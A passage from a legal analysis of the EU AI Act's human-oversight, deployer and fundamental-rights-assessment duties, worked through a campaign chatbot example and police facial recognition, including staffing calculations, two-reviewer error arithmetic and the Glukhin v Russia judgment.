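Monitoring also affects voters' freedom of expression. People tell a campaign chatbot what they think about parties, religion or immigration, and may be less frank if they know party staff can read the conversation. A careful provider would remove names and contact details from a transcript, then show the overseer only the part needed to judge the reply. Article 14 does not mention this conflict between overseeing the chatbot and keeping voters' opinions private, although its aim of protecting fundamental rights covers both.

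### Automation bias at the control panel

Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, so a provider could arguably comply with a warning in the manual. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) goes further in turning Article 14(4) into questions for providers of recruitment software. It asks which design choices reduce the bias, whether the interface supports that aim, and whether overseers know how over-reliance could harm the people affected. It also asks what information, such as confidence scores or explanations, the overseer receives to counter the bias. As the paper's questions acknowledge, scores can make matters worse if overseers trust them without checking how robust they are.

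The chatbot's overseer never sees most of its replies, so they are more likely to over-rely on the alerts than on the replies themselves, and to assume that the chatbot is working properly when no alerts appear. The provider could counter this by mixing some unflagged conversations into the queue. It could also hide the software's risk rating until the overseer has made a judgement, so that a "low risk" label does not influence that judgement.

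AESIA proposes a *forced error* mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice them. In the insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. For the chatbot, a copy of the control panel could contain a few invented conversations in which the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for postal votes. This mode goes well beyond making people aware of automation bias, and it seems more useful, since people can know about the bias and still succumb to it.

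### Interpreting the output

Point (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available. Overseers need an explanation to understand a score of 0.73 from recruitment software. They can read a chatbot's reply without one, but it is hard to work out why the chatbot wrote it and whether it will write the same thing to others.

The panel can help by showing the documents the chatbot retrieved, its instructions at the time and anything the software inferred about the voter. Asking the chatbot to explain its reply is less reliable, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it produced the reply.

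AESIA suggests *counterfactuals*, which show how the output would change if the input were different. An overseer could rerun a pensioner's question with the age changed to 25. If the chatbot promises the pensioner higher pensions and the younger voter lower contributions, it may be making promises that the party cannot keep at the same time. Neither voter could discover this, because it is visible only when the two answers are compared and each voter sees only one.

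### Disregarding, overriding and reversing

Point (d) requires that overseers be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. With the chatbot, the overseer might discard a drafted reply and send nothing, write a replacement, or try to undo the effect of a reply that a voter has already read.

The first two work only if the overseer can step in before the reply goes out, so the provider has to include a way to hold replies on chosen topics or take over a live conversation. Reversal is harder because the voter may have already read the message. The closest substitute is to send a correction to everyone who received the wrong answer, which the provider has to plan for. If the chatbot keeps no way to reach its anonymous visitors, the party can correct its website but cannot contact the people it misinformed. Keeping one,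 however, leaves the party with a record of who asked what. Storing a random session code for a few days, without a name, would be a reasonable compromise.

The recruitment questions also cover how the system alerts overseers when an override may be appropriate, and whether people can also override it outside the exceptional cases that the provider predicted. The second question matters because a panel that permits overrides only in cases on a fixed list would be hard to reconcile with the words "any particular situation". AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed or did and what the person finally did. For the chatbot, such a log would show whether staff corrected errors that hurt the party as readily as errors that hurt its opponents.

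### Stopping the chatbot in a safe state

Point (e) requires that overseers can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The phrase suits machinery, which is often safe when nothing moves. Speed matters for a chatbot too, because if a faulty update affects every conversation, a half-hour delay exposes more than 400 new conversations to it.

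But a blank screen may not be safe for voters. Suppose the overseer stops the chatbot at six in the evening on election day because it has begun inventing quotations from a rival candidate. This protects visitors from false claims, but it also cuts off those asking where to vote from information they need within hours. Freedom of expression includes receiving information, so both stopping the chatbot and leaving it running put a fundamental right at risk.

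In general, a party may stop campaigning whenever it likes and voters have other sources, so Article 14 should not be read as obliging a party to run an information service. But the provider can foresee that people will be mid-conversation when the chatbot stops, and directing them to another source takes little effort. AESIA similarly recommends pairing immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan that restores the process the system was supporting.

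For the chatbot, the provider could offer several degrees of stopping:

| What the overseer does | What voters still receive |
|---|---|
| Block one topic | Replies on other topics, and a link to the election authority for the blocked one |
| Stop all generated replies | Fixed texts on when and where to vote, checked in advance |
| Close the chatbot completely | A plain page giving the reason and the election authority's contact details |

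The system should display the fixed texts without using the language model, or the fault may carry over into the fallback. For the invented quotations, the second option seems the best safe state, because it stops the persuasion and keeps the voting information available. If the texts might be wrong, for example because someone tampered with the website, the overseer should shut everything down.

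A stop button can also be used to silence a political party. If the provider can remotely switch off a party's chatbot, it has power over that party's campaign. If the chatbot shuts down automatically after a certain number of alerts, opponents can try to trigger a shutdown by flooding it with provocative questions. It would be safer to let automatic measures block only a single topic and to leave a complete shutdown to a person, with the reason recorded.

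### The draft standard and the people who write it

Article 14 settles few of these design choices, and most providers will look to the harmonised standard for the rest. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page, the draft, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The contents list published by DIN divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The chatbot would probably need all three, since each would catch errors that the others miss or find too late.

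Several other headings cover problems that arise in the chatbot example, including the timeframe for reacting, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Disregarding, overriding and reversing are listed as separate functions, as is moving the system to a safe state. The list also includes limits on residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures, which suggests that a provider following the standard could not pass all the remaining risk to the deployer.

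The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, and testing would go further than Article 14(4)(b). Both clauses must be short, because they begin on the same page as the clause on interpreting outputs. The rules on remote biometric identification take up about three pages.

The headings list the subjects but not the thresholds, such as how quickly an overseer must be able to react. To find those, a reader must buy the draft, which DIN sells from €105.20. In an April 2026 letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman notes, however, that the Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards once they are approved. The Court has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

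The complaint to the Ombudsman about those records came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying. The group wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients and open up the committee's minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that its officials attend the committee as observers without voting rights, and that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the correct procedure and matches the law. Seven officials were registered as observers. The department responsible had also told the group that it held no documents indicating the experts' affiliations.

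Even after the Commission has reviewed and cited a standard, Parliament or a member state can formally object. The European Ombudsman accepted in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission's review is meaningful. But a reviewer who sees only the final text can't easily tell which safeguards the committee considered and dropped, or who argued against them. The Ombudsman's request for more transparency, published on 27 November 2026, relies on suggestions, which the Commission can decline to follow.

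Time pressure makes it harder to draft standards openly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, announced that a small group of already active experts would finalise six of the most delayed AI drafts before the wider working groups commented on them (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group can write faster, but outsiders, including specialists in elections or free expression, have less opportunity to influence a draft before its main choices are fixed.

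## What deployers must do

When the political party puts the chatbot on its website, it becomes the deployer and takes on the duties in Article 26. The exemption for systems already on the market can also exempt the party from these duties, because it refers to "operators", and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines operators to include deployers. If the provider first sold the chatbot in November 2027, just before the high-risk rules start to apply, and has not significantly changed its design since, the Act would not require a party using it in a 2029 election to assign an overseer.

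### Instructions, data and logs

Article 26(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use. The party therefore has a legal duty to follow the provider's advice on staffing and daily checks.

A lot therefore depends on how the provider words its instructions. If they say "monitor the chatbot regularly", nearly everything is left to the party. An authority can more easily check whether the party followed an instruction to "respond to every alert within ten minutes". The provider has a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because strict instructions make its product more expensive to run.

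Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. It can use employees, volunteers or a contractor, and arrange their shifts as it likes. It can't use this freedom to skip the measures, because Article 26(3) grants it "for the purpose of implementing" them.

Deployers must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the party uploads an outdated list of polling stations, it is at fault for the resulting errors, even if the software works perfectly. Campaign material is one-sided by design, so "representative" probably means that the material should cover what voters are likely to ask, not that it should treat all parties equally.

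The party must keep any automatic chatbot logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Conversations with a campaign chatbot reveal political opinions, so the party may have to remove names or delete some transcripts sooner. Six months is long enough for an authority to investigate after most elections, but its findings would come after people have voted.

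### Competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define these terms. The Commission planned to issue guidelines during 2026 on deployers' obligations, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

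For the chatbot, competence would include knowing the voting rules and the positions of the party and its rivals, and reading every language the chatbot replies in. Training would include practice on the control panel. The overseer would also need the authority to stop the chatbot without first calling the campaign manager, and the support of enough colleagues to handle the queue.

Article 4 imposes a separate duty concerning *AI literacy*, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The duty covers all providers and deployers, so it also applies to a newsroom or platform whose AI falls outside Article 14. It has applied since February 2025, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures "to support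 the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new version of Article 4 as an obligation of means, not a purely voluntary one. A deployer must make a real effort, but it doesn't breach the article just because an employee learns little from a suitable course.

The text doesn't support applying this softer wording to the standard for overseers. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of AI literacy refers only to "this obligation", the one in Article 4, while Article 26(2) requires overseers who already have the necessary competence. The party can keep an employee who fails the training on staff, but it shouldn't assign them to oversee the chatbot.

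Some deployers believe that compliance is "the vendor's job". A consultant who writes about this in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports meeting the belief repeatedly. The consultant expects that deployers will need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but the misconception is understandable because Article 14 is addressed almost entirely to providers.

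### How many overseers the chatbot needs

Suppose 2% of the chatbot's 20,000 daily conversations trigger an alert, and an overseer needs four minutes to read each one, check the facts and decide what to do. The party then has 400 alerts a day, which take about 27 hours to review. If each overseer can concentrate on this work for six hours a day, the party needs five overseers.

| What the overseers read each day | Hours of work | Overseers needed |
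|---|---|---|
| 400 alerts | 27 | 5 |
| 400 alerts and 200 random conversations | 40 | 7 |
| All 20,000 conversations | 1,333 | 223 |

If the chatbot runs all week and each overseer works five days, having five on duty each day requires employing seven. A national party could afford that during a campaign. It could hardly afford the more than 220 people a day needed to read every exchange, and most of them would be reading harmless ones about pensions.

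The total also doesn't show when alerts arrive. Even if they arrive evenly around the clock, they come slightly faster than one overseer can handle. They are more likely to cluster, for example after a television debate. If half of them arrive within four hours, the party needs four overseers at the panel throughout those hours.

The party will be most tempted to cut the four minutes allowed per alert. At two minutes, it needs only three overseers. The loss in quality may be hard to see, because most alerts are probably false alarms. If the chatbot makes 20 serious errors a day and the software flags all of them, the other 380 alerts are false alarms. An overseer who dismissed every alert unread would miss every serious error but still be right 95% of the time.

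### Laux and Ruschemeier on automation bias

Workload is one of several causes of automation bias that a provider cannot control. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act divides responsibility for the bias badly. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the bias and many of its causes arise at the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier cite psychological research that links it to tiredness, personality, training, workload, task complexity, accountability for results and the social environment, as well as to the interface and the information on it. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer draws up the rota, trains the staff and decides whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

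They attribute this mismatch to product-safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer. Some proposals during the negotiations would have shifted a significant part of oversight to deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 doesn't reflect them.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as a notification requirement and just put a warning in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be "effective", and they argue that the word loses its meaning if nobody checks whether a warning makes overseers more aware.

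Although Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers must make overseers aware of it, to the extent that deployers control its causes. They reason that what counts as "necessary" competence, training and support under that article depends on what Article 14 expects overseers to do.

This works well for training. For workload, Article 26(2) arguably goes further than the paper suggests. The paper criticises the Act for concentrating on awareness when other measures, such as a lighter workload, can reduce the bias without raising awareness. An overseer with six hours to review 400 alerts already knows they are rushing, and more awareness won't help. But Article 26(2) also requires necessary support, which can naturally be read to include enough colleagues to do the work. The provision is weaker on motives and social pressure. None of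 its four terms clearly covers an office where everyone wants the chatbot to keep talking to voters.

They also argue that a breach would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong decision rarely shows bias, since careful people make mistakes too, so an investigator would need to examine many decisions. Recreating the overseers' work as an experiment would probably cost too much, and there may never be a standard test that courts find useful. Psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

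An investigator must also know what the right decision would have been. In an example from earlier research, a provider of recruitment software treats it as a sign of unfairness when a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the best-performing group's rate. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test. Yet the employer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law may not follow the provider's formula. Overseers of a campaign chatbot have even less guidance for judging whether a reply misrepresents a rival's tax plan.

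The authors conclude that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Psychologists could review overseers' working conditions and the time stamps on their decisions.

That seems right for Article 14(4)(b), but too pessimistic for Article 26(2). Suppose the party assigns two overseers to the 400 alerts, with 12 working hours between them, or 1.8 minutes per alert. An authority could establish this from the rota and the logs, without proving what anyone was thinking or which replies were wrong. It would still have to show that 1.8 minutes is too short. This is easy if the provider's instructions specify four minutes, because the party has then also breached Article 26(1). If the instructions are vague, the authority would again have to rely on experts.

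Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names, may lead overseers to make the opposite error and distrust correct outputs. They suggest that the legislators may have been willing to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines don't gain decision-making power. But an overseer who blocks every reply about immigration to be safe prevents the party from making lawful political arguments and voters from reading them.

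They propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all the relevant biases and hold both providers and deployers responsible. Testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect little enthusiasm for the cost and offer an expert-approved checklist as an alternative. A standard would have limited effect on the party, however, because the presumption of conformity applies to the AI system and nobody certifies the party's rota. The simplest solution would be for the standard to make providers include staffing and training requirements in their instructions, which deployers must follow.

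### Whether a campaign employee can protect voters

Article 26(2) does not require overseers to be independent, so the party can appoint someone from its own campaign team. The omission looks deliberate, because the Act explicitly requires independence elsewhere. Under Article 31, outside bodies that assess high-risk systems must be independent of the provider, and their assessors may not be directly involved in designing, marketing or using such systems.

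A party employee who oversees the party's chatbot has every reason to act on errors that hurt the party. If the chatbot gives the wrong election date, for example, the party may lose its own supporters' votes. An insider also knows the manifesto and can reach the people who have to fix the problem. The conflict of interest arises with errors that help the party, such as a false quotation that embarrasses a rival, because the employee who removes it may have to answer to a disappointed campaign manager.

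Hiring an outside firm would help only somewhat, since the party would still be paying it. Putting a public official in charge would be worse, because the state could then interrupt one party's conversations with voters during an election.

A better arrangement would keep the overseers inside the party but outside the campaign's chain of command. They could report to the party's legal officer, follow written rules for stopping the chatbot that the party adopts before the campaign, and receive no bonus tied to the campaign's success. An outside reviewer could check a sample of the logs each week for errors the overseers didn't act on. Article 26(2) doesn't expressly require any of this, but an employee who expects to lose their job for pressing the stop button has no real authority to press it.

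With these protections, a campaign employee can probably protect voters from plain factual errors, though it is much less realistic to expect the employee to police misleading but effective persuasion.

### Monitoring, suspending and reporting

Deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. Article 26(5) adds two stricter duties.

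If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. The deployer doesn't have to wait for proof of harm. If an update makes a chatbot tell some voters that they are not entitled to vote, a handful of transcripts should be enough to trigger these duties.

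The express duty to suspend use refers to use "in accordance with the instructions", so it may not apply if the danger arises only because a local branch ignored them. The party would still be breaching Article 26(1) for as long as the misuse continued, so it would have to end the misuse, though not necessarily switch off the chatbot.

The deployer's second duty is to report *serious incidents* immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Under the amendments summarised in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a provider that also developed the language model behind the chatbot sends its own incident reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

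Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and, under Article 3(49)(c), malfunctions that lead to "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". This definition doesn't cover every harm to a fundamental right. A chatbot that publishes voters' conversations fits it, because EU data protection law forbids the disclosure. A chatbot that invents a quotation from a political rival is harder to fit, because the Charter doesn't generally bind private parties and someone would have to identify another EU obligation that the false quotation infringed. The errors that most harm public debate may therefore never appear in the incident reports.

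Article 26(5) doesn't mention partial suspension, but blocking one topic should be enough if the fault clearly affects only that topic.

### Telling people about the system

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. For example, an employer that uses software to sort CVs must tell applicants. The provision may not cover voters who chat with a political party's chatbot, because the chatbot tries to persuade them rather than decide anything about them. Under the Act's transparency rules for chatbots, they should still learn that they are talking to a machine. The case for applying Article 26(11) is stronger if the party also uses the software to decide which voters receive which message.

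The paragraph does not require the deployer to name the overseer, describe the oversight or explain how to report an error. A "report this answer" button on a chatbot would be cheap and would help overseers find mistakes that the alerts miss.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must also inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. This matters for expression where, for instance, software evaluates staff by analysing how they communicate.

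### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers, before they first use a high-risk system, to assess how that use may affect fundamental rights. The duty was one of the most contentious parts of the negotiations. Parliament added it to the Commission's original proposal, as Gill-Pedro recounts in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page covers three groups of deployers using Annex III systems:

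- bodies governed by public law
- private entities that provide public services
- deployers of systems for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance

The duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links private providers of public services to tasks in the public interest, such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. Police forces must also complete this assessment before they can be authorised to use live facial recognition in public spaces.

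The party with the chatbot probably falls outside all three groups. A state agency for civic education that offers an AI-based voter advice application would fall within the first. It would have to cover six points:

| Required content | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | Voters answer questions on its website and the application recommends parties |
| For how long and how often | Around the clock for six weeks before the election |
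| Who is likely to be affected | Users, especially first-time voters and speakers of minority languages, and candidates |
| Specific risks of harm | Misstated party positions, biased recommendations, exposure of political opinions |
| How it will carry out human oversight | Who checks recommendations, how often, and who can take the application offline |
| What it will do if a risk materialises | Corrections, internal responsibilities and a complaints procedure |

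The agency must update the assessment if any of this changes. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template. The Digital Omnibus lets the agency refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy in the relevant parts. That saves work, but data protection officers may have little experience with political pluralism, so the assessment could cover privacy in detail and barely address freedom of expression.

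In the oversight entry, the agency must describe how it will carry out the measures in the provider's instructions, but Article 27 does not expressly require evidence that they work. "Two trained employees review alerts daily" would meet this requirement even if those employees have time for only half the alerts. An authority that reads the assessment could ask for the staffing calculation, and a conscientious agency would include it.

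### How to assess expression

Article 27 doesn't prescribe a way to measure risks to rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) proposes a method for EU-funded research projects. It isn't official guidance, but it is meant to match the Act's requirements. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights.

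The ban on averaging is valuable for freedom of expression. If the agency protects users' data very well but its application regularly misstates a small party's positions, the good result on privacy can't offset the bad one on access to information. The agency could estimate the likelihood of such errors by testing the application against the parties' published programmes. Their severity would rise as the election approached, because there would be less time to correct them.

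Self-censorship is harder to rate. Some people will avoid the application because they don't want a state agency to know their politics, and they won't file complaints. The agency would have to ask them, for example through a survey or community organisations. Recital 96 suggests involving representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate", but does not make this compulsory.

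A rating cannot establish whether a restriction on speech is lawful, so the assessor also has to apply the Charter's test. That takes legal knowledge that an IT department may lack. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to require fundamental rights expertise among assessors and to base the benchmarks on human rights standards.

ENNHRI also wanted the Commission to emphasise that the main purpose of the Article 27 assessment is to prevent violations. This is a fair criticism of the article, because its last point concerns what the deployer will do once a risk has materialised. The article does not expressly forbid the deployer from going ahead when its own assessment finds a serious risk.

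The template for the fundamental rights impact assessment could address some of this by including better questions, but it can't add deployers to the list in Article 27. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft, which the AI Office developed with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and the AI Office is also looking for deployers to test it on their own systems.

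### Who does not have to assess

Most private deployers are not on that list. Article 27 does not require a political party, or an advocacy group in a referendum campaign, to assess the effect on voters' rights before running a persuasion chatbot. The same is true of a consultancy that targets political advertisements for a party. A private employer that uses AI to evaluate its staff and a private arena that uses facial recognition on its visitors are also normally exempt.

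The result for elections is lopsided, because the civic education agency, which has no candidate to promote, must assess its application, while the party trying to change people's votes need not assess its chatbot. There are reasons to treat them differently. The Charter binds public bodies more directly, and having to explain campaign methods to a state authority could itself burden political speech. But the assessment only requires a deployer to think through the risks and report them, so a short version for parties would be a modest burden.

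There may be some room for argument about whether the duty covers political parties funded mainly by the state. The Act does not define "bodies governed by public law", but EU procurement law uses the phrase for certain bodies that serve the general interest and receive most of their funding from the state. Applying that meaning to a political party would be a stretch, because parties are supposed to be independent of the state. The explanatory notice accompanying the draft template addresses which deployers the duty covers.

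Article 27 would not apply to platforms' ordinary moderation and recommender systems even if it stopped distinguishing between public and private deployers, because those systems are not high-risk.

National law could fill part of the gap. Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system's effect on rights more rigorously before public bodies use it. On this view, a member state could require its police or civic education agency to consult affected groups and publish the results, but it could not impose stricter design rules on the company that sells the software, because the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. The argument concerns public-sector deployers. A member state that wanted to extend the assessment to political parties would also have to justify the burden on their freedom of expression.

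## Two-person checks on facial recognition, and their effect on protest

Remote biometric identification is the only high-risk use for which Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers. A typical system compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of wanted people. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates and similar systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be.

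Article 14(5) covers any "action or decision" based on a match. A guard who walks over to question someone because of a match has already acted on it, so two people must each confirm the match first. The provider could enforce this by withholding the alert from staff on the ground until both reviewers have entered their answers. The rule applies to private arenas that scan their visitors as well as to police forces.

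Recital 73 makes the rule easier to comply with by allowing both reviewers to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Under the recital, it could also be enough for the system to log the two checks automatically. Article 12(3) requires those logs to identify the people who verified each result, so an investigator can at least see who confirmed a wrong match.

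### The exception for police and border authorities

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police chief cannot waive the requirement for lack of staff, because the exception needs a basis in law. The exception removes only the second reviewer, so the rest of Article 14 still applies, including the overseer's ability to disregard a match.

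There is a reasonable case for some exceptions. If a camera may have spotted an abducted child at a railway station at night, and only one trained officer is on duty, waiting for a second could mean losing the child. But the Act requires two reviewers because a wrong match can do serious harm, and the harm is often worst in the areas the exception covers, where a mistake can lead to arrest or deportation.

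Article 14(5) does not specify how legislators should show that the two-person requirement is disproportionate. A waiver for urgent searches would be much easier to defend than one for all police work, since an officer examining last month's footage can usually wait for a colleague. National law must also respect the Charter, and the Court of Justice has required individual human review of automated matches in airline passenger data.

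### Live identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. In all three cases, the police may use it only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for.

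A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. Under Article 5(3), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*.

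A police force cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that "real time" includes any processing without significant delay. The same camera can do both live and later identification, so the classification depends on how the police use it.

### Identification from recordings

Article 26(10) covers police searches of recorded images, which the Act calls *post-remote* identification. If the police are looking for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts that others can check and that relate directly to the crime.

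Under that exemption, police who have a clear photograph of an unknown person throwing a bottle at a protest can search for the person's name without asking a court. If taking part in the protest is itself an offence, they could argue that any photograph of a participant is enough for such a search.

The article also forbids searches "in an untargeted way", without a link to a criminal offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. This should prevent the police from identifying everyone at a lawful demonstration just to have a list of names. The protection is less certain when the authorities have banned the demonstration, because it could depend on whether a court treats a petty offence as a "criminal offence" in EU law. How national law classifies the offence does not necessarily settle that question.

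The rules on live and retrospective facial recognition both forbid the police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. This protection is weaker than Article 14(5) because one reviewer may be enough, and a brief stop to check someone's papers may not count as such a decision.

| Provision | Use it covers | Required human check | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
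| Article 5 | Live police use in public spaces | No adverse legal decision based solely on the output | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 14(5) | Live and later use by any deployer | Two separate confirmations before any action, unless the exception applies | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(10) | Police searches of recordings | No adverse legal decision based solely on the output | 2 December 2027 |

The last two rules will not apply to most older police systems until August 2030. In the meantime, EU data protection law allows the police to process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary.

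### Two reviewers and a crowd of 50,000

Suppose a court has authorised the police to use facial recognition to look for ten terrorism suspects, all of whom are in a crowd of 50,000. If the system wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else, it produces about 50 false alerts. Even if it also finds all ten suspects, only one alert in six is correct.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer confirms 20% of the false alerts and 90% of the genuine ones.

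| Who must confirm the match | False matches confirmed | Suspects confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| One reviewer | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Two independent reviewers | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Two reviewers who always agree | 10 | 9 | 47% |

If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, two reviewers working independently will both confirm 4% of them, or two out of 50. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the police pay for two reviewers but still stop ten innocent people, the same number as with one.

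Real pairs will usually fall in between. If *p* is each reviewer's rate of wrong confirmations and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, the probability that both confirm a false match is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, this is 12%, or six people. The second reviewer then prevents only half as many wrong confirmations as an independent reviewer would, though two names would still appear in the log beside every match.

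In this example, the second check also misses about one more of the ten genuine suspects, because both reviewers must recognise each one. That may be acceptable when the police are looking for a thief, but less so when they believe someone is carrying a bomb. This is probably the best argument for a narrow exception to the two-person rule.

The 0.1% in the example is the chance that a person triggers a false alert after the system has compared their face with the whole list. Suppliers may instead quote an error rate for each comparison between two faces, so the meaning of the figure needs checking. With 1,000 people on the list, an error rate of 0.1% per comparison would give about 50,000 false matches in the same crowd, too many for any team of reviewers to check properly.

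### What makes two reviewers independent

Article 14(5) requires the reviewers to verify a match "separately" but does not define the word. At a minimum, the second reviewer should not know what the first decided. If a sergeant confirms a match and then asks a constable for a second signature, the constable has to contradict a superior to reject it. The system should therefore hide the first decision until both reviewers have finished, and send the case back if they disagree.

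Even if the second reviewer cannot see the first reviewer's answer, the same information on the screen may influence both. Displaying "97% match" above the photographs, for example, pushes both towards confirming the match. As with the chatbot's risk ratings, the provider could hide the score until each reviewer has made a judgement. It could also vary the order in which the reviewers see the cases.

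Two reviewers will still make some of the same errors even if they never speak to each other. The system selects people who look like someone on the list, so its false alerts are the cases hardest to judge by eye. If the camera has captured a blurred face under a cap, both reviewers are judging from the same bad photograph. A better camera angle, or a record showing that the person on the list was in prison that day, can help more than another person looking at the same picture.

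Ideally, one reviewer would compare the faces and the other would also look for evidence that the match is wrong. Asking the person in the crowd for identification would often show whether the match is right, but the police would then be acting on the match before the second reviewer had confirmed it.

An organisation can measure how independent its reviewers are. Suppose two reviewers check the same 500 pairs of photographs of different people, and each wrongly confirms 100 as matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 20 pairs. If both are wrong on 80, the second reviewer catches only 20 of the first reviewer's 100 mistakes.

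### Glukhin v Russia

Correct identification can also cause harm, as in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object".

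Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the police had used facial recognition, first on the pictures and then live on the metro's cameras. The police file did not mention it, and Russian law did not require the police to record its use. The Court still accepted that they had used it, partly because the government did not expressly deny it and offered no other explanation for how the police had found him so quickly.

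The judges unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and freedom of expression. Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and his offence was minor. The judges held that using intrusive technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly. They also held that live use needed the strongest justification, but they did not rule out facial recognition for investigating serious crime.

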